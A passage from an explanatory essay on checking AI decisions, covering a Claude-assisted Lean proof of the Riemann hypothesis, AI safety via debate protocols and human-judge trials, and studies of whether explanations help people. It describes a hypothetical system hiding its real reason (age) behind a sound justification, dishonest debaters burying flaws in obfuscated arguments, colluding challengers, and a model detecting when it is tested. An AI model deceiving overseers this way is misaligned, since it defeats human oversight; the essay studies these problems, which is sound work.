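If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the primes would deviate from their expected pattern by amounts that grow roughly like *x*⁰·⁶ as one counts up to larger numbers *x*. The proof constructs certain weighted sums over the primes and shows that they stay below *x* to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout some stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out, where ε can be as small as one wishes. With ε = 0.01 the power is 0.59, and a zero at 0.6 would push the sums over that limit somewhere in any stretch that is far enough out. So no such zero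 exists, and the same reasoning rules out every real part above 1/2. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across 1/2, so none of them can lie below it either.

The only difficult part is showing that the sums stay so low. To prove this estimate, Claude's method uses a chain of about √*x* transformations called theta lifts, along with results from several distant parts of number theory. Naskręcki's guide records separate machine checks of the steps that follow from the estimate, which is assumed in those checks. A mathematician can therefore understand those steps fully while relying on the kernel's check for the estimate.

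Rubinstein wrote a longer guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It reduces the difficult estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by about 1 December two other projects had published step-by-step accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI had written much of both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full.

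A few days later, a group at the University of Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević said it had turned the entire proof into a readable article with a clearer logical structure. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, the group used its own AI platform and believes its account was the first. People are now reading AI-written explanations of an AI-written proof. This is less of a problem here than it was for METR's investigators, because a mathematician who doubts a page can work through its argument or look for the matching step in Lean.

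Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, had expected that his colleagues could shorten a readable proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. He adds in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding it could lead to new conjectures and fields.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not accepted the proof, and its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as set out in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that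 those rules date from before AI could do such work. The institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

### What a checked proof may lack

The mathematician Terence Tao describes three stages of mathematical work in his essay *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*. Beginners reason loosely, from examples and pictures. They then learn to justify every step. Experienced mathematicians go back to intuition, which they can now trust because they know how to turn it into a rigorous argument when needed.

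A proof can meet every demand of the middle stage and still give a reader nothing to use in the last. Knowing that the kernel accepted a proof doesn't help anyone guess which step would fail if the problem were slightly different, or where else the method might work. Nearly everyone in the field already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao said in March 2026 that people value such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He said Alpöge's proof would take time to digest, though there was at least a human author to consult.

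The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects harsher reactions from others. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking why, and that the proof doesn't explain why at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Alpöge says he intends to understand it and write it up properly.

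The call for understanding stands even if progress does not require it. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, though no one had yet reported understanding the original proof from end to end. An independent check confirmed that the new code compiles and relies on three extra axioms, which Axiom had declared. These axioms stand in for published theorems, and someone still has to check that they match. If the extension holds up, a proof's reasoning can be applied to new cases before anyone understands it.

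### The same theorem for a different reason

Parts of the short editions use different arguments from the long one. The checks guaranteed that both versions prove exactly the same five statements, but they did not test whether both prove them in the same way, and no one needed them to. A person who mastered all 76,000 lines would know why the Riemann hypothesis is true but might still be unable to explain much of what Alpöge released on 20 November.

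Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the result by a different, more intuitive route and went further. He told Live Science that Claude's approach was like taking big machines to an archaeological site to extract a treasure, while people dig carefully because they want to understand how it came to be buried there.

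For a decision, this is the difference between a justification and the system's actual reason. Suppose a second AI system reads the father's file and writes a clear page arguing that a hospital should refuse him because his lungs are failing and few patients in his condition survive. Every sentence could be true and the argument sound, but the page would not give the first system's reason if that system had refused him because he was 70.

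If the question is only whether this man should have a bed, a sound justification is enough. Doctors can judge the page on its merits, and a refusal that is right for good reasons remains right even if the system reached it for bad ones. But the page doesn't show them that the same system might refuse the next patient, a healthier woman of 70, because of her age.

A justification for a hospital decision is also less conclusive than a mathematical proof. If mathematics is consistent, a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis rules out a valid disproof, but a good case for refusing the father does not rule out an equally good case for treating him. When 60 patients need 40 beds, many lists of whom to admit are defensible, and a capable system could probably write a persuasive page for each.

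Short versions aren't guaranteed either. In the 1990s a second team cut the four-colour proof's list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that the proof assistant Coq had checked in full. Both versions still needed a computer to check more cases than a person could reasonably work through by hand.

### What the hospital cannot state

The hospital could use Lean for part of its problem. It could specify that the list must have 40 different names, that each must belong to a waiting patient, and that no one may get a bed ahead of a patient with a higher forecast chance of survival. A proof could show that a given list meets these conditions, and several kernels could check the proof in time. The forecasts would enter the proof as assumptions, as Axiom's three extra axioms did, so the kernels could not check whether a patient with a 30 per cent forecast really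 has a 30 per cent chance of survival.

The larger obstacle is the statement to be proved. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis claims, so the people who read Mathlib's version knew what to compare it with. There is no such agreement on which 40 patients are the right ones. To save the most lives, a hospital should choose the patients whose survival depends most on getting a bed, but to save the most years of life, it should give more weight to the young. If the hospital wrote both aims in Lean, the system could produce a different list for each, with a proof that the list met its aim. All six kernels would accept both proofs, and the father might have a bed on only one of the lists.

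## Checking a decision through argument and sampling

Lean can check the hospital's list against a rule that someone has written down in advance, but many objections to the list would depend on judgement. A doctor might say that one woman's heart is too weak for intensive care to help her, and no kernel can test that. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to use human judgement sparingly, called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score if two equally strong players finish the game from there.

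### Twenty rounds over a million numbers

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,048,576 numbers. One, the claimant, gives the total as 5,000,100. The other, the challenger, correctly disputes this, since the true total is 5,000,000. A judge adding one number a second would need 12 days to find the total.

Instead, the judge asks the claimant for the totals of the two halves of the list. The claimant gives 2,500,060 and 2,500,040, and the judge checks that they add up to 5,000,100. The challenger has added up the list and found that the second half comes to 2,499,940, so it disputes that half. The claimant must then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds 1,024 numbers remain in dispute, and after 20 rounds only one. The claimant says this number is 103, but the judge looks it up in the list and finds that it is 3.

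An honest challenger always wins against a false total. Two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so at least one half must be wrong. The same is true each time a wrong half is split, until only a single wrong number is left. This works whether the claimant spreads the error over the list or puts it all in one place. If the total is true, the claimant can give true totals at every split, so the challenger never has a wrong half to name. In both cases the judge does 20 additions and looks up one number.

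A judge without a challenger could check numbers at random, which works if errors are common. When one number in a hundred is wrong, 300 random checks will find a mistake 95 per cent of the time. But if only one number in the whole list is wrong, 300 checks have less than one chance in 3,000 of finding it.

The challenger is guaranteed to win only if it can work out which half is wrong, which here means doing a million additions. It must also try to win, since a challenger that colluded with the claimant could name a correct half. And the judge must be able to check that the halves make up the whole, and to check the last number against a list that neither system can alter.

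In principle, 51 rounds of halving would narrow a dispute over the hospital's 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to a single operation. That would settle whether the computer ran the model correctly, which hardly anyone doubts. The systems could dispute the list itself by arguing about pairs of patients. With 40 people admitted and 20 refused, the list implies 800 judgements that one patient should come before another. The challenger could name the pair it considers most clearly wrong, and a doctor would compare two files instead of 60. Comparing pairs would miss any complaint about the list as a whole, such as that hardly any poor patients are admitted.

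### From sums to harder problems

Irving and colleagues used halving to settle a count of prime numbers, and they also proved a much more general result about *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in PSPACE can be settled by a debate of manageable length in which the judge does a manageable amount of work, provided both sides play perfectly. A judge working alone under the same limit on work can solve only the problems in a class called P, which most computer scientists believe is far smaller.

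Even a debate with one statement from each side can help check whether a few facts about a patient are a sufficient reason for a neural network's decision. The claimant names five facts as sufficient. The challenger looks for a combination of the other facts that would reverse the decision, and the judge runs the network once on that combination. A perfect challenger finds such a combination if one exists.

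But if the network uses 200 yes/no facts, the challenger might have to search 2¹⁹⁵ combinations. The theorem allows this because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity theory results as analogies. Their hopes for real debates depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can test.

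"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit appeared in a handwritten picture. One defended the right digit and the other a wrong one. The judge, a simple neural network, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time, whereas the judge on its own recognised only 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

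In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, the claimant writes out its whole computation, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater does little more work than the computation itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

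People often disagree, so in another version the claimant predicts how many of them would accept a step. For example, an AI system reviewing research on caffeine and learning might leave out a study because it expects three-quarters of human raters to see a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, people rate the study, and the claimant wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw. This works only if small shifts in people's judgements can't change the final result much. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to those shifts. Under the published protocol's settings, one disputed step needs millions of ratings even when the result shifts no more than the judgements do. Those settings were chosen for a proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer ratings.

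The main limitation is that the claimant must write out the full argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if people consistently misjudge some kinds of step.

### Errors that neither side can find

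If the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters can go back to splitting a claim into smaller claims and following one of them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this, which they call the *obfuscated argument* problem. When they had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

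The simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest claimant says there are none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The challenger knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it guesses at every split, it will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim and lose.

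A judge could perhaps learn to distrust this trick, but dishonest debaters in the physics debates used a more general method. They picked a related claim that would be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. They assumed the claim was true, then did the same with another. After many repetitions, a debater defending a false answer had collected enough false assumptions to support it, and nobody could easily tell which assumptions were false.

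A long, dishonest argument with few flaws looks almost the same to the judge as a long, honest one. In both cases, one side says that the argument is sound, and the other says that there is probably a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge examines is correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if following its steps at random would reveal that it was wrong. The judge therefore relies on sampling again, and the argument must be either short enough for a random search to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

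Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the challenger to say where the error is. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. The prover and estimator repeat this with the chosen claim, and a person judges the last one.

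Suppose one of a dishonest prover's ten claims is false, but the prover doesn't know which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't find.

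The same rule makes things harder for an honest prover, because an estimator that slightly doubts every claim can defeat a true conclusion that needs all of them. The protocol guarantees an honest prover a win only if its argument is *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. For a conclusion that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, so a doubt of 1 per cent about each step could be enough to defeat it. If a conclusion needs only a majority of studies to show that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4.

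With three levels of splitting, an honest prover can rely on a reward of only 1/ρ⁴. This is 1 in 256 for the drug and 1 in 100 million for the chain of 100 steps, far too weak a signal to train a system on. When an argument is unstable, the prover loses on average, even if the conclusion is true. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for those.

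The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge could still be wrong about a particular patient. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the right answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how the first version defined stability. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead looks for checks of similar efficiency that need only one system and no opponent.

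### Trials with human judges

None of these theorems shows that people can judge a debate well. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. In a debate, one person defended the right answer and another the wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations from the story that the software marked as genuine. In a *consultancy*, the judge instead questioned a single person, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

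Human judges took part in 413 sessions, some with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. In the sessions where people did the arguing, the judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. If debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. In the debates, the judges saw only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. They were also overconfident. When they reported at least 95 per cent confidence, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

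When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, for the arguments. Both people and AI models acted as judges:

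| What the judge had | Human judges correct (%) | AI judges correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60 | 48 |
| A consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| A debate | 88 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters and consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The human results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations.

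In both studies the debaters knew more than the judge because they had read the story, which is different from being able to reason in ways the judge can't follow. The judges had verified quotations to rely on and no strong opinions beforehand, and the researchers had chosen questions on which careful readers agreed. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently for political or ethical questions. The dispute over the bed list is ethical, and the doctors who judge it may well have strong opinions about age.

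Later results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve comparably in most settings, and some became less accurate. People's accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The p-value for this rise was 1.0, so the data give no evidence of a real gain, although the paper presents it as a benefit that carries over. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared supervision in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between supervisor and system, but in all four games success became rarer as the supervised system grew stronger.

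### Letting other AI systems do the reading

A person can't judge a debate about 60 patients in the one minute the hospital has. Debate is mainly a training method, in which developers reward a system for answers that survive challenge. Once the system is in use, Irving and colleagues would let it answer without a debate, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the challenger running and accept the answer unless the challenger objects. Human time is scarce even in training, so Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting that model decide most debates.

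At 400 million tokens a minute, the rate OpenAI gave METR's investigators, AI readers could go through the hospital system's 10,000 tokens of reasoning 40,000 times before the deadline. However, Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were swayed by which debater came first and by the length of the arguments, so the researchers ran each debate in both orders and limited the number of words.

The hospital would then have to decide whether to trust the readers. It could have a second AI system check the first and a third check the second, but it would have to decide whether to trust each of those too. Extra readers also help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 10 per cent of the errors in a system's reasoning. If their misses are independent, three readers together will miss only one error in a thousand. But if half of the errors each reader misses are ones that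 every reader of this kind misses, three readers together will miss just over 5 per cent, and adding more readers can't bring that below 5 per cent.

Debate can have the same weakness. Irving and colleagues point out that a claimant much stronger than its challenger may be able to lie without being caught, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. This makes the sides equally strong, but it also gives them the same blind spots. If the model has learned from old hospital records that patients without families do badly, and treats this as a medical fact, both sides may accept it.

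The chain of checkers has to end in something people trust for a reason other than another checker's approval. With a formal proof, it ends in a proof checker's kernel that is short enough for programmers to read. A debate can end in one step that a person judges. Where neither is possible, people usually rely on how often the system has been right.

### Trust in a reliable process

Some philosophers think that a good record, properly established, is enough. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people are right to trust a computer simulation if it is a reliable process, even though they can't follow its steps. This view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On that theory, people can know what they see without knowing how their eyes work. Doctors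 also gave patients aspirin, with good evidence that it worked, for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first, verification and validation, tests whether the program calculates correctly and whether its results fit the world. The second, robustness analysis, tests whether the results hold up when assumptions change. The third is the history of earlier successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge. The hospital could gather all four by comparing survival forecasts with what happened to past patients, making small changes to a file to see whether the verdict flips, keeping a record of mistakes, and asking specialists to review the method.

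A record of this kind is weak evidence about new kinds of decision. If the hospital reviewed 1,000 decisions and found no mistakes, it could be 95 per cent confident that the system is wrong in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases. But if a new virus caused patients' lungs to fail in an unfamiliar way, the 1,000 decisions would include no such patients, and the system could be wrong about all of them despite its record. The hospital would have a similar problem if it replaced the model with a newer one.

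Even for familiar patients, the hospital can see only whether the people it admitted survived, not whether those it refused would have survived with a bed. A record from tests is also weaker evidence if the model can detect when it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could.

A reliabilist can answer that experts should notice when a patient is unlike the earlier ones and stop relying on the system. That rule works well if experts can see the difference, as with a new virus. It helps less if the system has started to rely on a pattern that no expert knows about. Debate has an advantage here because it examines the decision about this patient and doesn't need a record of similar patients. But the hospital would still need a record of past debates to trust the verdict, and so far much of that record comes from questions about short stories.

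### What the judge knows after a debate

The judge has seen only one of the million numbers by the end of the dispute. If the claimant loses, the judge knows exactly where a mistake is. If the claimant wins, the judge knows that a challenger with a reason to find a mistake failed to show one, but still doesn't know what most of the list contains.

The judge may not understand the step that decides a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference. The debaters agree that the free functor from **Set** to **Group** is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can see that the conclusion follows and pick the right winner without learning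 what the proof is about.

Some researchers hope for more. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a co-author of both trials with the science-fiction stories, hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, the process will end with a human who "fully understood why that answer is correct". A debate can achieve that when the whole reason is short, as it may be for a question about a story. When the reason is longer, Irving and colleagues say it is the entire tree of arguments and counterarguments, which is too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree, and that path is only evidence of what the rest contains.

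Suppose a doctor upholds the bed list after a debate about two patients, a man with kidney failure and a woman with pneumonia. The doctor has compared their files and can defend the choice between them. But if another patient's daughter asks why her father didn't get a bed, the doctor can tell her only that the challenger could have disputed that decision and chose a different pair instead.

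## What people learn from explanations: the experiments

The doctor who judged the debate learned about two patients. Even if the hospital gave her a short, faithful account of how the system ranks everyone, she would still have to understand it and use it to notice when the system goes wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with simple models and volunteers without special training.

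### Apartment prices with the working shown

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum. Its simplest version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

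In the first experiment, some people saw these weights and others saw only the predicted price. Some had the two-input model, and others had an eight-input version that made nearly the same predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

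People who saw the two weights were best at guessing the model's output, and people who saw all eight were worst, behind those who saw none. But predicting the model better didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input version. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

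The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the weights were shown the cause of the error, yet they corrected it less than people who saw only the model's price. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States.

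Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. People who knew the weights had also just guessed the model's high price, which may have pulled their own estimates up. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the weights again corrected the error less, so the guess can't have been the only cause. The difference between the groups essentially disappeared when a red message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

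A hospital could copy both remedies by flagging unusual files and asking doctors for their own judgement before they see the system's. But the doctors don't have time to form their own judgement first and still meet the deadline. The results may also differ for doctors, because the participants were members of the public paid a flat fee of at most $2.50. A specialist might spot an impossible blood result no matter how many weights were on the screen.

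### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

A good explanation should help people reject bad advice. In nearly all of the many earlier studies that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people it was helping, so an explanation could have raised their scores just by making them follow the AI more often. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people spotted the fakes 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent.

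In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their studies had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

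On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, more than either alone. Adding an explanation made no real difference, at 88 per cent. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. As an invented example, suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by two points on the 84 per cent of reviews that the AI gets right and lower it by ten points on the rest. Overall, that is a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 1.6, so average accuracy would barely change. If the same thing happened in medicine, the loss would fall entirely on patients the system had misjudged.

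On the book reviews, explanations instead improved people's accuracy by about five per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were easy for people to see, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to ignore the AI.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem. When one of the researchers picked out the key phrases by hand, people did not become significantly more accurate. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option they might need to explain, including wrong ones. A participant who got bad advice therefore read a competent case for it, as a doctor might if a model wrote a page in favour of refusing the father. The researchers also tried adding the case for the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. (The judges in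 the debate trials did gain from hearing both sides, but they also had verified quotations to rely on.)

Both studies are older than today's language models. A larger review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, all published by mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) cites research showing that users' expertise and cognitive biases can greatly affect how they rely on an AI. It also describes *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that make people think harder about the advice and its explanation. Making people price the apartments before they saw the model served much the same purpose.

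### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Nobody in these experiments had to learn an idea that was new to humanity. To test whether people can, researchers used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

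AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines that it had considered. At each position, the network's activity is a list of numbers, as in a language model. The researchers looked for a set of weights *v* that gives the preferred line a higher score than the worse one at every step, and made the weights as small as possible in total so that most of them would be zero:

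minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step *t* of the line AlphaZero prefers, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the worse line. Each solution *v* is a candidate concept, something that increases along the preferred line but not along the worse one. For lines that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

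To select only new concepts, the researchers compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, activity from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from the human ones. They then tested whether each concept could be taught by showing positions that illustrated it to another AI system that hadn't learned it. A concept passed if the second system improved faster at similar positions.

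In one of these positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. AlphaZero moves the queen back to the first row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, but most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them with examples instead of words.

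The participants were four of the world's best grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores come from the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The last column is calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with sets of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

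| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 42 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 33 | 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Third | 25 | 42 | 2 of 12 |
| Fourth | 38 | 44 | 1 of 16 |

All four players improved, though at least one concept didn't get across. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16, so luck could explain the result. The study also had no control group that did both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's moves, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice or from the second set being easier.

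An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Players could have scored higher just by noticing that the right moves in these puzzles tended to be quiet and surprising, without learning any particular concept. But the grandmasters' comments showed an understanding of AlphaZero's plans, which suggests they learned more than that. The study is good evidence that the best human players can learn some machine-made ideas. It provides no evidence about the concepts that failed the teachability test, or about what an ordinary club player could learn.

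### Explanations that models liked and people didn't learn from

The grandmasters learned from examples, but a hospital would probably ask a language model to explain its method in words. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether such explanations teach people anything in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). The title comes from a demanding standard for machine learning proposed in 1988 by Donald Michie, who also wrote about Thompson's chess table. A system meets the standard if people who study its explanations do better on new problems than people who study the examples alone. The researchers measure the benefit by subtracting the second group's average score from the first's, so it can be negative.

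The experiment used a strategy that people can learn in one sitting. An electrical circuit has one faulty part, and each test rules out some of the parts that could be faulty. The best test splits those parts as evenly as possible. With eight possible parts, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54 bits on average.

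A learning program worked out the strategy as computer code, and language models turned the code into plain English. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for technical errors before using them, so false statements couldn't account for any failure to teach. They analysed results from 144 people: 40 learned only from examples with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by human experts instead. Everyone then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy.

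Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on any of the three tasks. Yet for two tasks from earlier studies, AI judges had rated explanations from the same process above hand-written ones that had successfully taught people. A developer who relied on those ratings would have replaced the hand-written explanations with unproven ones.

The experts' explanations may have helped people who did well on their first question. Among these 56 people, those who read the experts' explanations chose better tests on the circuits than those who learned alone, while the language models' explanations made no detectable difference. Ai and colleagues call this result exploratory, and with 56 people spread over three groups, it could easily fail to replicate. Reading an explanation can take more effort than solving the problem without it, and they suggest that the experts' explanations worked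 better because they were brief and focused on the central rule, while the models' were longer and more polished.

Models from 2025 or earlier wrote the explanations, and newer models may explain better. The readers also couldn't ask questions. Even so, the strategy can be stated in one sentence and is far simpler than anything a hospital system is likely to use.

### Many details under one concept

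People can usually hold only four to seven unfamiliar items in mind at once. Experts get round this limit by grouping many details under one concept they already know, which psychologists call *chunking*. In a 1980 study by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, a student practised repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours, and the longest list he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. He was a runner, and he remembered groups of digits as race times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

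In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master had almost no advantage.

Doctors also have concepts of this kind. An intensive-care doctor who hears "septic shock" thinks of an infection, dangerously low blood pressure and several test results, and knows what is likely to happen next. If the hospital's system ranks patients by something close to septic shock, a short account can name it and the doctor will understand. If the system uses a pattern that no doctor has learned, the account has to list the details, and the doctor, like the chess master shown a random board, has no familiar concept to group them under.

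How often that would happen is hard to say, but chess again offers a hint. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the model's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers might still contain the concepts in a form the test missed.

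People can learn new patterns, but slowly. The student needed 230 hours for one kind of list, and Simon and Chase estimated that nobody becomes a grandmaster in less than about ten years. Hospital staff could learn to understand their system in the same way, by studying past cases and predicting its decisions, but they would have to do this well in advance, because the minute before the beds are allotted is too short.

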